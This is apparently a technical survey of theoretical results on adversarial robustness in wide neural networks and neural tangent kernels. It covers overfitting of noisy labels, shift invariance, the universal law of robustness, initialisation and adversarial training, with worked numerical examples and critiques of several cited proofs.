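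With d = 1, s = 1, n = 1,000 and all constants set to one, training should stop near t = 1,000^(2/3) = 100. By then the network has learned about ten patterns, so noise adds 10/1,000 = 0.01 to the error, and the part of f* it has not learned adds about the same. An attack of radius 0.1 also adds 0.1² = 0.01. An attack of radius 0.01 adds 0.0001, which is negligible next to the sampling error.

The stopping time doesn't depend on the budget r, so the same network can be used for every budget, and training doesn't require adversarial examples. The stopping time does depend on s, which is usually unknown. Hou and colleagues construct a separate kernel method that adapts to an unknown s, but its guarantee is worse by a factor of log^5 n.

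### What happens at the noisy points

Now let training continue until the predictor fits every label. If the noise is normally distributed, f* is bounded and n r^d grows with n, then

R_A ≥ D log(n r^d)

for some constant D > 0 and all large n. A ball of radius r around a test input contains on the order of n r^d training inputs, and at each of them the predictor outputs the label with its noise included. The attacker only has to move the input onto the training point with the largest noise. Among k normal noise values with standard deviation σ, the largest is about σ√(2 log k), so the squared error is of order σ² log k.

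With 1,000 points in one dimension, r = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, an attack can reach about 200 training points. The largest noise among them is typically about 0.9 in magnitude, which gives a squared error of about 0.8. Without an attack, a predictor that joins neighbouring points with straight lines has an average squared error of two thirds of the noise variance, or 0.06, if f* is nearly flat between those points. The attack therefore makes the error more than ten times as large.

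This also happens after a finite training time. Hou and colleagues prove the same bound for all times beyond n^(6/d+1), because by then the predictor is almost indistinguishable from the exact fit. In the example this is 10^21, compared with the recommended time of 100. The exponent is probably larger than necessary. The smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is proportional to the distance between the two closest training inputs, which is typically about n^(−2/d). This suggests a time nearer n^(2/d+1), or 10^9 in the example.

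*Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for ReLU kernels on a sphere, ordinary error stops shrinking towards zero earlier, once training passes a time of order n^((d+1)/d), which would be a million here. Adversarial risk is never lower than ordinary error, so it can't shrink to zero either. Experiments are needed to show what happens at training times between 100 and a million.

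### Small ordinary error, large adversarial risk

It might seem that the attack only magnifies a failure that is already visible on clean inputs. Haas and colleagues found a way to fit noisy labels exactly with an ordinary error that vanishes as n grows, which makes it possible to separate the two. They add a narrow spike to the kernel. In the version that Hou and colleagues analyse, the kernel is

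K_n(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + n^(−1/5) exp(−‖x − x′‖/n^(−3/d))

Two different training inputs are almost always so far apart that the second term is negligible between them, so in effect it only adds n^(−1/5) to the diagonal of the Gram matrix. Ridge regression, a smoother form of kernel regression that doesn't fit the labels exactly, also adds a constant to the diagonal. The predictor from the kernel with both terms is therefore a smooth ridge fit with a thin spike at each training input, just tall enough to reach the label.

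With 1,000 points in one dimension, the spikes at the training points are about 10^−9 wide and together cover about a millionth of the interval. A random test input almost never lands on one. But the nearest training point is typically only 0.0005 away, so an attacker who can move the input by up to 0.1 can reach about 200 spikes. Hou and colleagues prove that the adversarial risk again grows at least like log(n r^d).

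A gradient attack would probably miss these spikes, because the predictor's gradient reveals a spike only when the input is very close to it. The predictor could therefore appear robust under PGD even if its true adversarial risk is large. An attacker with the training data would know exactly where the spikes are.

Haas and colleagues extend the idea to networks by adding a small, high-frequency wave to the ReLU activation. They trained such a network, with 20,000 hidden units, on 15 points. It fitted the noise exactly and still came close to the lowest possible error on ordinary inputs, but they did not test it against adversarial attacks.

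### Any method that fits the noise

The proof of the logarithmic bound uses nothing about the NTK except that the predictor passes through the labels. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, turn this into a limit on every method that interpolates, including networks with any architecture. They allow a predictor to miss each label by up to δ, and show that this adds one term to the best achievable risk: the average over x of

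E [ max over training inputs within r of x of (|ξ_i| − δ)² ]

where only noise values larger than δ count. Their smoothness class differs slightly, since it bounds derivatives everywhere and not just on average.

If δ is at least a suitable multiple of √(log n), it exceeds practically all the noise values. The extra term is then negligible, because a smooth predictor close to f* almost always lies within δ of every label without bending towards the noise. If δ stays below a fixed multiple of the noise level, the outcome depends on r. An attack much shorter than n^(−1/d), the typical spacing between training inputs, rarely reaches a training point and adds only about n r^d to the risk. Once r is comparable with the spacing, the risk no longer shrinks to zero. For somewhat larger r it grows like log(n r^d) and eventually exceeds the risk of a predictor that always outputs zero.

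More data therefore makes an interpolating predictor less robust to an attack of fixed size. Peng and Yang simulated this with the target x + cos(3x) and attack size r = 0.1, raising the number of training points from 80 to 300. The adversarial risk of a standard local polynomial fit fell from 0.191 to 0.121. A variant that passes through every label had its adversarial risk rise from 1.233 to 2.246, even though its ordinary error shrinks at the best possible rate.

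### Risk curves during training

Hou and colleagues computed the kernel predictor over time on three datasets: a noisy sine curve in one dimension, a similar function of five variables, and medical records with ten measurements for predicting the progression of diabetes. They used attack radii of 0, 0.02 and 0.05. All the risk curves fall to an early minimum and then rise. The rise is steep for the sine curve, while on the other two datasets the risk levels off at a high value.

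They take the rise on all three as confirmation of the logarithmic bound, but only the one-dimensional data are consistent with that explanation. With 400 points in five dimensions and r = 0.05, n r^d is about 0.0001, so the attacker almost never reaches a training point. The rise there more likely comes from the ordinary error of fitting noise, which occurs with the ReLU kernel even without an attack.

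They also trained an actual network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on ten points in one dimension. Its adversarial risk followed the same U-shape. The learned function was smooth when the risk was lowest, but had sharp peaks at the noisy points by the end of training. This illustrates the mechanism well, but on very little data, and their theorem about finite networks doesn't cover this network because it requires at least two hidden layers. The theorem also requires extreme widths. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the width must reach 10^12 before the gap between the network and the kernel predictor falls to 0.1. The square of that gap equals the 0.01 sampling term in the earlier example.

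Peng and Yang found a similar pattern in a smaller network with three hidden layers, trained on 300 cars to predict fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its median ordinary error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Under an attack that could change each input by a tenth of its range, the error rose from 1.313 to 3.042, although the last figure is uncertain by about 1.2. The adversarial error was lowest at epoch 20 and the ordinary error at epoch 30. This is compatible with the theory, which gives the same stopping time for both only up to a constant factor. Stopping when ordinary validation error is lowest may therefore be slightly too late to minimise adversarial error.

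Smoothing the finished predictor is an alternative to stopping early. Hou and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each test input many times, discarded the most extreme outputs and combined the rest. This kept the adversarial risk stable in one dimension up to a training time of a million, but it worked poorly on the five-dimensional and diabetes data. This is likely because the noise covers dozens of training points in one dimension, so their errors cancel, whereas in five dimensions, with 400 points, it reaches only about as far as the nearest one.

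### Why the spikes are out of reach for images

The theorems apply when the dimension d stays fixed while n grows, which is far from the situation with image data. Suppose an attacker can change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255. If the 50,000 training images were random points in the cube, the expected number within reach of a test image would be 50,000 × (16/255)^3072, which is effectively zero. Real photographs are more alike than random points, but two of them nearly always differ by more than 8/255 in at least one of these numbers. The attacker can therefore almost never move a test image onto a mislabelled training image, so sharp peaks at noisy points are unlikely to explain why image classifiers are fragile. Some exactly fitted kernels also resist attack on image data.

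The positive result has a similar problem because it requires s > d/2. For CIFAR-10, the true function would need derivatives of order above 1,536 whose squares have a finite average. Early stopping may still help on images, but this theorem gives little reason to expect it.

### Exact fitting without noise

Exact fitting can also harm robustness when all the labels are correct. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, study this in linear regression with more input dimensions than training examples. Training from zero weights leads to the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Their analysis allows only perturbations at right angles to the true weight vector θ*, which leave the correct answer unchanged.

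Suppose θ* has length 1 and there are twice as many dimensions as examples. The fitted vector then contains half of θ* plus an unwanted part of length 0.5 at right angles to it. The missing half of θ* and the unwanted part contribute equally to the risk on ordinary inputs, which is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. An attacker can exploit only the unwanted part. With an attack budget of 0.4, the paper's formula gives an adversarial risk of 0.77.

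Shrinking the fitted vector by a quarter stops it from fitting the training labels exactly. The ordinary risk rises to 0.53 because the predictor captures less of θ*. But the unwanted part of the vector also shrinks, so the adversarial risk falls to 0.73. Even without noise, then, the exact fit is best for clean inputs but not for attacked ones. Ridge regression shrinks the vector in much the same way, and stopping early has a closely related effect.

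Donhauser and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 3. They removed ambiguous images by discarding any that took at least one of three test networks more than 100 epochs to fit. Networks whose training was stopped early were still more robust than those trained to the end. Hao and Zhang (2024) prove in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that, when labels are noisy, the exact fit with the smallest norm in such linear models is always vulnerable in the setting where its ordinary error is small.

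### From numbers to classes

Most work on adversarial examples concerns classification, where the logarithmic growth has no direct counterpart because an answer is either right or wrong. An attacker can still exploit wrong labels that the classifier has fitted if training points are within reach. Suppose that 1% of the labels are wrong and an attacker can reach 200 training inputs of the same true class. The chance that at least one has a wrong label is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%, and a classifier that fits all the labels gives the wrong answer there.

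Fitting labels also requires less in classification, because only the sign of the output has to be right. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible adversarial risk, if the perturbations are moderate. Their result does not contradict the regression theorems, which concern predictors that reproduce noisy numerical labels and attackers who can reach them. Donhauser and colleagues found that flipping some training labels can even make an adversarially trained linear classifier more robust, because it can then no longer fit all the data, though choosing the right ridge penalty worked better.

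## How architecture, activation and depth change the kernel's robustness

A network's design affects the kernel predictor only through the kernel, so researchers can compare two designs by putting each kernel into the same formula with the same training data, without training either network. The strongest kernel features of different architectures looked alike on photographs, but some design choices, such as shift invariance, still change how much an attacker has to alter an input. A shift-invariant network gives the same answer when the content of an image moves sideways or up and down.

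### Two images with one dot each

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) studies a training set of two images, each with d pixels. Both images are grey (0) except for one pixel, which is bright (+1) in the first and dark (−1) in the second. Shifts are circular, so pixels that leave at one edge come back at the opposite edge.

A linear classifier w · x can use the dot alone, with a weight of 1 on that pixel and 0 on all others. The two images are then 2 apart in the direction of w. This gap is the margin, and an attacker has to move an image by half of it, or 1, to reach the boundary.

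A shift-invariant linear classifier must put all d shifts of an image in the same class. Over these shifts, every pixel visits every position once, so the average of w · x is

(Σ_i w_i)(Σ_i x_i)/d

If all the shifts of one image lie above the threshold and all those of the other lie below it, their averages do too. The classifier can therefore separate the images only if they differ in total brightness. The best w of length 1 has the value 1/√d at every pixel, so the margin is the difference in total brightness divided by √d. For the two dots this is 2/√d, so at 28 by 28 pixels the margin falls from 2 to 0.071.

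### The same limit in wide convolutional networks

Neural networks are not linear in their inputs, but the NTK shows that wide ones become linear on this problem. The training images are x and −x, so the predictor at a new image z is proportional to K(z, x) − K(z, −x). With the two-layer ReLU kernel, the terms that contain the angle cancel, and the fully connected predictor is

f(z) = (z · x)/(x · x)

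Singla and colleagues get the same function using a kernel that also accounts for training the output weights. This function classifies an image by its dot, so its margin stays at 2 for any d.

Their convolutional network applies each filter to every patch of the image and averages the responses over all positions, a step called global average pooling. Its kernel is the average of the fully connected kernel over all pairs of patches, one from z and one from x. The angles cancel again, and the sum over all positions removes everything except brightness:

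f(z) = Σ_i z_i / Σ_i x_i

An attacker can bring this to zero by changing every pixel by 1/d, a perturbation with an l2 length of 1/√d. The contrast is even larger in the l∞ norm, where the attacker needs a perturbation of size 1 against the fully connected predictor, which means erasing the dot, but only 1/784, or about 0.0013, against the convolutional one.

Singla and colleagues found the same distances in trained networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions, about 1 for the fully connected network and about 1/√d for the convolutional one. The convolutional result doesn't need infinite width. Since max(u, 0) − max(−u, 0) = u, the outputs of a two-layer convolutional ReLU network without bias terms at any image and its negative can differ only by a multiple of the image's total brightness. Lowering every pixel of the bright-dot image by 1/d and raising every pixel of the dark-dot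 image by 1/d makes them exact negatives with zero total brightness, so the network gives both the same output and must misclassify at least one. This holds for any width and any training method, including those that learn features.

The argument depends on the two classes being negatives of each other. Ordinary image classes also differ in edges, textures and contrast, which a nonlinear shift-invariant network can use.

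### Shift invariance on real images

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), fully connected and shift-invariant networks reached similar clean accuracy, but the fully connected ones retained more of that accuracy under ten-step PGD. The most controlled test used one convolutional design on MNIST, with 1,000 filters as large as the image. Without padding, this design is an ordinary fully connected network. More circular padding lets the filters slide further, which makes the network more shift-invariant. The predicted label stayed the same after a random shift for 18% of images without padding and 98% with the most padding, while robustness fell as padding increased.

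Comparisons between standard architectures are weaker evidence of a link between shift invariance and lower robustness, because the networks differ in many other ways, including size and clean accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, AlexNet's predicted label stayed the same under shifts 78% of the time, compared with more than 85% for the other convolutional networks, and AlexNet was the most robust of them. Two vision transformers were also less shift-invariant and more robust than comparable ResNets.

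Singla and colleagues also constructed data on which shift invariance improves robustness. Each class consisted of sine and cosine waves of certain frequencies, so shifting an image produced a combination of waves from the same class. With 50 waves per class, the average distance to an adversarial example was 0.272 for the convolutional network and 0.129 for the fully connected one. With random perpendicular vectors instead of waves, the distances were 0.033 and 0.113 respectively. All the waves have zero total brightness, so no shift-invariant linear classifier could separate the classes. The linear margin therefore does not reliably indicate what a nonlinear convolutional network can do.

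Later work on symmetry is also mixed. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) proposes improving robustness without adversarial training by using layers whose features rotate or rescale with the image. In *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026), exact invariance to circular shifts mainly protected a network against circular-shift attacks, which are a different threat from small pixel changes.

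### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A convolutional network also has far fewer free weights than a fully connected one with the same number of units. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that the number of weights limits robustness in any architecture. They measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the l2 length of the input change that caused it. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels more closely than the noise level, by a fixed amount. Up to logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of order

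√(nd/p)

About n parameters are enough to fit the labels, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 takes about nd.

The main assumption on the data is isoperimetry, which holds, for example, for points spread evenly over a unit sphere of high dimension d. Under isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value at most inputs. The probability that it differs from its average by more than a fixed amount is at most about exp(−d/L²).

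In outline, the proof starts with a function fixed before the data are drawn and labels that are random signs. The function cannot output both +1 and −1 often, so it fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithms, a model with p parameters of bounded size can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

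Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with results from adversarially trained MNIST networks of different sizes. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If the images' effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet it would require 10 to 100 billion, while robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative, since the effective dimension and the noise level are both guesses. They also note that the law may not apply to networks whose training is stopped early, because it covers only models that fit part of the noise.

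Their proof needs bounded weights, and they constructed three-layer networks with very large weights that violate the law. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved that two-layer ReLU networks cannot violate it this way. Each hidden unit bends the function along one flat surface, and bends along different surfaces cannot cancel, so a small Lipschitz constant limits the size of every bend. With m hidden units, the constant must be at least of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes other assumptions, including independent samples and a single output. Others have extended the law to common classification losses, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) recounts.

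The law's lower bound is zero for every NTK, because an infinitely wide network has infinitely many parameters. The law can be used to show that a model has too few parameters to be robust, but not to determine which large models are robust.

### Random features and the role of the activation

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, looked for that distinction in two models that both start from zero output and fit the labels exactly. The first is a random-feature model, a two-layer network in which training changes only the output weights. The second is the linearised two-layer network, in which training changes the hidden weights. They measure the sensitivity at a new input z:

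S(z) = ‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖

To first order, a perturbation whose length is a fraction δ of ‖z‖ changes the output by at most δS(z). Since the labels are of order 1, the paper calls a model robust if S stays bounded as the dimension and the training set grow.

For random features with m hidden units, they prove that S is at least of order n^(1/6) however large m is. They assume that the inputs have length √d and mean zero, the labels contain independent noise, m is much larger than both n and d, and n is smaller than d^(3/2) by a logarithmic factor. The activation h must also be smooth, with a nonzero average slope E[h′(ρ)] over standard normal inputs ρ.

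The first step of the proof removes the labels. The trained predictor is linear in them, so its gradient is A(z)Y for some matrix A(z). The noise in Y is independent of the signal and cannot reliably cancel against it, so if the noise has standard deviation σ,

S(z) ≥ (σ/2) ‖z‖ ‖A(z)‖

where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The next step splits A(z) into the inverse of the Gram matrix and an "interaction matrix", which measures how the gradients of the features at z align with the features of the training inputs. Both matrices use features with their mean subtracted. When n is at least d, the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is at most of order mn/d.

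The last step computes the interaction matrix, and the activation enters here. Its size is about E[h′(ρ)]² m√(n/d). Putting the pieces together gives a sensitivity of at least order

√d × m√(n/d) / (mn/d) = d/√n

The number of hidden units cancels. Because n is below d^(3/2), d/√n is larger than n^(1/6).

The average slope measures how much of the activation is linear. If it isn't zero, the random features contain a linear function of the input, and the model uses it to fit part of the noise. A linear function has only d coefficients, so adding hidden units doesn't make that part of the fit smoother. An even activation, where h(−u) = h(u), has zero average slope and avoids this problem. One example is h(u) = u².

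For the linearised network with an even activation, Bombari and colleagues prove an upper bound. If n is at most of order m, and m at most of order d, the sensitivity is at most of order

log m × √(nd/p)

where p is the number of weights. This matches the universal law up to the logarithm, so for this model enough parameters are also sufficient.

The two theorems differ in both the trained layer and the activation, and the experiments suggest that the activation matters more. On simulated data with 1,000 dimensions and up to 1,600 training points, both models' sensitivity levelled off as the models grew when the activation was tanh, an S-shaped curve, but kept falling when it was u². With tanh, the linearised network's sensitivity levelled off at about ten times the other model's. The difference between activations also appeared on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial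 Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers built on random features for the Gaussian kernel became more robust as the number of features grew. The theorem allows this as long as the improvement eventually stops.

The positive result applies only when the training set has fewer examples than the input has dimensions, because bounded sensitivity requires m to exceed n by a logarithmic factor, while m can be at most of order d. MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, does not meet this condition. A linearised network with an even activation also gives x and −x the same output, so it could not learn to distinguish the bright dot from the dark one.

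A deeper problem is that, on this kind of data, bounded sensitivity rules out even simple functions. The function f(x) = x_1, which returns the first coordinate, has a gradient of length 1 and therefore a sensitivity of √d, or 28 for MNIST. By isoperimetry, a function whose sensitivity is bounded everywhere outputs almost the same value at most new inputs, even if it fits every training label. Such a model is robust mainly because it has learned little that applies to new inputs. Data that fall into well-separated clusters, one for each class, can avoid this problem, but the theorem for the linearised network doesn't cover such data.

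### Width, depth and starting weights

Bombari and colleagues set the initial function f_0 to zero. Zhu and colleagues keep it, and study how its scale interacts with width and depth in fully connected ReLU networks. Their perturbation stability is

P = E |∇f(x) · (x̂ − x)|

where x̂ is a random point within distance ε of x, and the average runs over inputs, perturbations and starting weights. A smaller P means a more robust network. The perturbation is random, so P measures average robustness and not resistance to an attacker.

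Their bounds for lazy training cover three standard ways to scale the starting weights. Take inputs of length 1 and a network with ℓ layers, m units in each hidden layer and k outputs. For He initialisation, in which the hidden weights have variance 2/m, P/ε is at most of order

√(ℓ³m/d) exp(−m/ℓ³) + √(k/d)

The first term bounds the effect of training, and the second comes from the initial weights. As the width m grows, the first term rises until m is about ℓ³/2, where ℓ is the number of layers, and then falls toward zero. With ten layers, it peaks at a width of about 500 units, ignoring constants. Depth increases the bound only through the first term, so it has almost no effect once m is much larger than ℓ³.

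The paper's NTK initialisation uses larger weights in the last layer and, in wide networks, smaller ones in the first. Its bound has the same form, with √(ℓ³m/k) in the first term and 1 as the second. LeCun initialisation halves the variance of the He weights, which multiplies the whole bound by 1/√2 for each layer beyond the second, or by 1/16 in a ten-layer network.

The exponential factor rests on a doubtful step. The proof bounds the probability that training changes the gradient by more than a given amount, then applies the bound to arbitrarily small amounts, where it isn't valid. Applied this way, the bound would imply that training almost never changes the gradient of a very wide network. Without this step, the argument leaves a term of order √(m/d) for He initialisation, which grows with width, as do the earlier bounds that Zhu and colleagues set out to improve. It is still plausible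 that robustness levels off in very wide networks, because neither the kernel predictor nor the typical size of f_0 depends on the width.

The experiments support the conclusions better than the proof does. Zhu and colleagues trained MNIST networks with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 16,384 units per layer. At every depth, P first rose with width and then fell. P increased with depth under He initialisation and decreased under LeCun initialisation.

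They left the lazy regime by making the starting weights so small that training had to change them by many times their initial size. For two-layer networks early in training, they prove that P then falls steadily with width, without the initial rise. In the experiments, P was also much lower than in lazy training. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025), which is mainly about networks for graph data, likewise derives a robustness bound that depends on the size of the starting weights and the number of training epochs.

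Comparisons across depth need some care because, on the standard view, the kernel predictor of an infinitely wide network stops depending on the training data as depth goes to infinity. St-Arnaud and Carvalho (2025) dispute this in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*.

### Where the measures disagree

These results use different measures of robustness, so a network can look robust by one measure and fragile by another. Singla and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and Zhu and colleagues measure the average effect of a random perturbation. The universal law concerns the steepest slope of the network's output anywhere, while Bombari and colleagues use the slope at a new input.

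Robustness differs most between random and adversarial perturbations. In d dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so an adversarial perturbation of the same length changes a single output about 1.25√d times as much, or 35 times for MNIST. In *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) analysed the worst case for random networks with the same scaling as Zhu's NTK initialisation. For very wide networks with ℓ hidden layers and no bias terms, the l2 Lipschitz constant is of order √(d ln(eℓ)). This expression doesn't depend on width and grows by a factor of only 1.8 from one hidden layer to ten. With d = 784 and inputs of length 1, such a network has outputs of size about 1 and a gradient of length about 28. A random perturbation of length 0.1 changes the output by about 0.08,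 while one of the same length along the gradient changes it by about 2.8 to first order, enough to flip most predictions.

P, the sensitivity and the Lipschitz constant also depend on the scale of the output. Dividing a classifier's output by 16 reduces all three by a factor of 16, but doesn't change its decisions or the distance to an adversarial example. Before training, a ten-layer network with LeCun initialisation differs from one with He initialisation only by this scaling. LeCun initialisation can still improve robustness after training has brought the outputs up to the size of the labels, because less of the gradient then comes from f_0. The result outside the lazy regime has the same weakness, since a smaller gradient may only reflect a smaller output. In a ReLU network without bias terms, f(x) = ∇f(x) · x, so if the gradient tends to zero as width grows, the output does too. The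 theorem therefore describes a stage at which a very wide network has hardly begun to fit its labels.

A predictor's slope may be steepest where few inputs fall. For example, the spiked predictor of Haas and colleagues has a very large Lipschitz constant, but its sensitivity at a typical new input can still be small.

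## Adversarial training in the infinite-width limit

Most of the results so far concern networks trained on clean inputs and attacked only at test time. Adversarial training, the standard defence, uses an attack such as PGD to perturb the training inputs anew at every step, and trains the network on the perturbed inputs with their original labels. Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, quote a typical result for CIFAR-10, where a wide ResNet reached 95% accuracy after ordinary training but only 46% robust accuracy, under PGD with a budget of 8/255, after adversarial training. Adversarial training that goes on too long also leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test inputs while it keeps rising on training inputs.

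### The kernel between clean and attacked inputs

Let x̃_i be the attacked version of training input x_i at time t. With squared loss, the weights now follow the gradient at the attacked inputs:

dθ/dt = −c Σ_i (f_t(x̃_i) − y_i) ∇_θ f_t(x̃_i)

By the chain rule, the output at any input x moves at the rate

df_t(x)/dt = −c Σ_i K(x, x̃_i) (f_t(x̃_i) − y_i)

The errors are now measured at the attacked inputs, and the kernel is evaluated between x and the attacked inputs instead of the clean ones. For the outputs at the clean training inputs, the matrix K(X, X̃_t) replaces the Gram matrix K(X, X). *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) calls this matrix the mixed tangent kernel. It is generally not symmetric, because the kernel value for clean image i and attacked image j can differ from the value for clean image j and attacked image i.

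Shi and colleagues use it to prune networks before training. They look for a sparse subnetwork whose mixed kernel and outputs on attacked images match those of the full network at initialization, so that the two evolve similarly during adversarial training. They also suggest that the coupling between clean and attacked images explains why adversarial training can give both accuracy and robustness. This explanation seems doubtful, because the same kind of mixed kernel appears whenever one trains a network on one set of inputs and tracks its outputs on another.

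The equation no longer has a simple solution, because the attacked inputs change as the network learns. The table of K's values at those inputs changes too, even in an infinitely wide network, where the function K itself is constant.

In the earlier example, the two training points are at a right angle and labelled +1 and −1. If an attacker turns each point 15 degrees towards the other, the mixed kernel has 0.443 on the diagonal and 0.075 off it, compared with 0.5 and 0 for the Gram matrix. Ordinary training ends with an output of 0.73 at the attacked version of the first point. Training on these fixed attacked points raises that output to 1, but the output at the clean point overshoots to 1.10. The largest squared error within the attacker's reach is now about 5 degrees on the other side of the clean point, so the attacker moves there and the kernel values change again.

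### Convergence to the best nearby network

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, prove convergence without solving the equation. Their result applies to a two-layer network with a smooth activation and zero output at the start of training. Among all networks whose weights lie within a total distance R of the starting weights, W* has the lowest worst-case loss on the perturbed training inputs. If the width is at least of order R⁴/τ², then within about R²/τ² steps the trained network's loss under the training attack is at most W*'s worst-case loss plus τ.

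The attack can be any rule for choosing perturbations, so the loss may jump when the weights change slightly, and the usual analysis of gradient descent fails. The proof instead uses an argument from online learning, where the loss function can change every round. Near the start, the network is almost linear in its weights, so a gradient step moves them closer to W* whenever the network does worse than W* on the current attacked inputs. W* does reasonably well on all attacked inputs, because its loss on them can't exceed its worst-case loss. While the network's loss exceeds that of W* by more than τ, each step reduces the squared distance to W* by an amount proportional to τ times the step size. The squared distance is at most R² at the start, so the number of such steps is limited.

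The guarantee covers only the training inputs and the attack used in training, and it applies to the best training step rather than the last. For deep ReLU networks with H layers, the proof adds a projection that keeps the weights within the allowed distance, and it requires a width of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷.

This is useful only if W* is itself a good network, so Gao and colleagues assume that some function in the kernel's space comes arbitrarily close to the right label at every allowed perturbation of every training input. They then show that a sufficiently wide network can approximate that function with weights near their starting values. For the squared ReLU activation, they replace the assumption with a condition on the data, but the number of hidden units then grows as (1/τ)^(d+1). This factor is 10^785 when τ = 0.1 and d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image.

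### Is there a robust network in the lazy regime?

Wang and colleagues proved that one gradient step fools every network in their version of the lazy regime. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, they infer that the assumption may be false. They mention two differences between the settings, the smooth activation and the tied output weights, but say these may be unimportant.

The choice of activation probably doesn't matter, since Montanari and Wu's theorem for random networks covers general activations. The perturbation budget doesn't distinguish the results either, because the convergence theorem allows any budget too small to turn inputs with different labels into each other. This normally includes the budget of order 1/√d in the fragility theorem.

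Wang and colleagues also note that the convergence result concerns training inputs, while theirs concerns test inputs. But their corollary holds for any data distribution on the unit sphere, including one that draws from the training inputs, so the two results would still conflict in a setting that satisfied the conditions of both.

The tied output weights do matter. Gao and colleagues use them for mirrored initialisation, which removes the random gradient that the fragility proof needs.

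Both theorems let each weight vector move by up to a constant divided by √m. This constant stays fixed as the input dimension grows in the fragility theorem, but can grow with the dimension in the convergence theorem, where it depends on the data, the budget and the target loss.

The two-point example shows that a robust network can exist with mirrored initialisation. If the two points lie in 784 dimensions, fitting both labels moves the weights of a very wide network by a total distance of 2. A perturbation of length 1/√784 along the sphere can then change the network's output by at most about 0.22. The outputs at the two training points are +1 and −1, so a perturbation of this size cannot change the sign of either.

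Both theorems can therefore be true, and the reply doesn't refute the assumption. The open question is how large R has to be on real data. The experiments by Wang and colleagues are mildly encouraging. Once the weights could move far enough, adversarial training with a projection step produced robust networks on the digits 0 and 1, and those networks still had their random f_0.

### Replacing the assumption

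Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, prove that a robust network exists if the training inputs are far enough apart. They take inputs of length 1 and require every two of them to be at least δ apart, with δ(δ − 2ε) ≥ γ > 0 for a budget ε. Their robust function is

f*(x) = Σ_i y_i q(x_i · x)

where q is a polynomial close to 1 when x is within the budget of x_i and close to 0 when x is near any other training input. Each training input thus has its own plateau at the height of its label. A two-layer ReLU network near its starting weights can approximate f* at all inputs at once, and adversarial training then reaches a loss of at most τ under the attack it trains on.

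The required width is polynomial in d and in (n/τ)^(1/γ), where n is the number of training inputs, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the dimension. The numbers involved are still very large. For random inputs and a budget of 1/20, γ is about 1.4. With 50,000 inputs and τ = 0.1, q can have degree about 300 in the proof, and the bound on its coefficients has more than 500 digits.

Li and Telgarsky train a two-layer ReLU network with the logistic loss against an attacker who always finds the worst perturbation, and stop once the weights have moved a set distance. They prove that as the number of training examples n grows, the network's adversarial loss on new inputs approaches the lowest that any function can achieve, even if the labels are noisy and the data are not separable. Reaching the best possible robust accuracy also requires choosing the right output threshold between the classes,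 which may not be zero.

They use a width of only √n, or about 224 hidden units for 50,000 inputs, because their bound on the gap between training and test loss grows with width when inputs are perturbed. They leave open whether the gap itself grows. No efficient algorithm is known for finding the worst perturbation. Their stopping point probably comes well before robust overfitting begins, so the theorem doesn't show that longer training does harm.

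Both results are consistent with the fragility theorem because their proofs also make f_0 negligible. Zhang and colleagues use output weights so small that f_0 vanishes as the network widens, and Li and Telgarsky multiply the output by n^(−1/6). To compensate, training has to move the weights further than the fragility theorem allows.

### A closed form for the attacked network

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, recover an explicit formula by simplifying the attacker. Their attacker has no fixed budget. It moves each training input continuously up the gradient of the loss for a search time S, with a strength η_i(t) that may differ between inputs and change during training. They also freeze the slope of the network at its initial value, ∇_x f_0(x_i). If G_i is the squared length of that slope, the error grows exponentially during the search:

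f_t(x̃_i) − y_i = exp(η_i G_i S) (f_t(x_i) − y_i)

The attack therefore multiplies each clean error by a factor. Fu and Wang also use the ordinary kernel K(x, X) in place of the mixed one. Averaged over random starting weights and with c = 1, the trained function is
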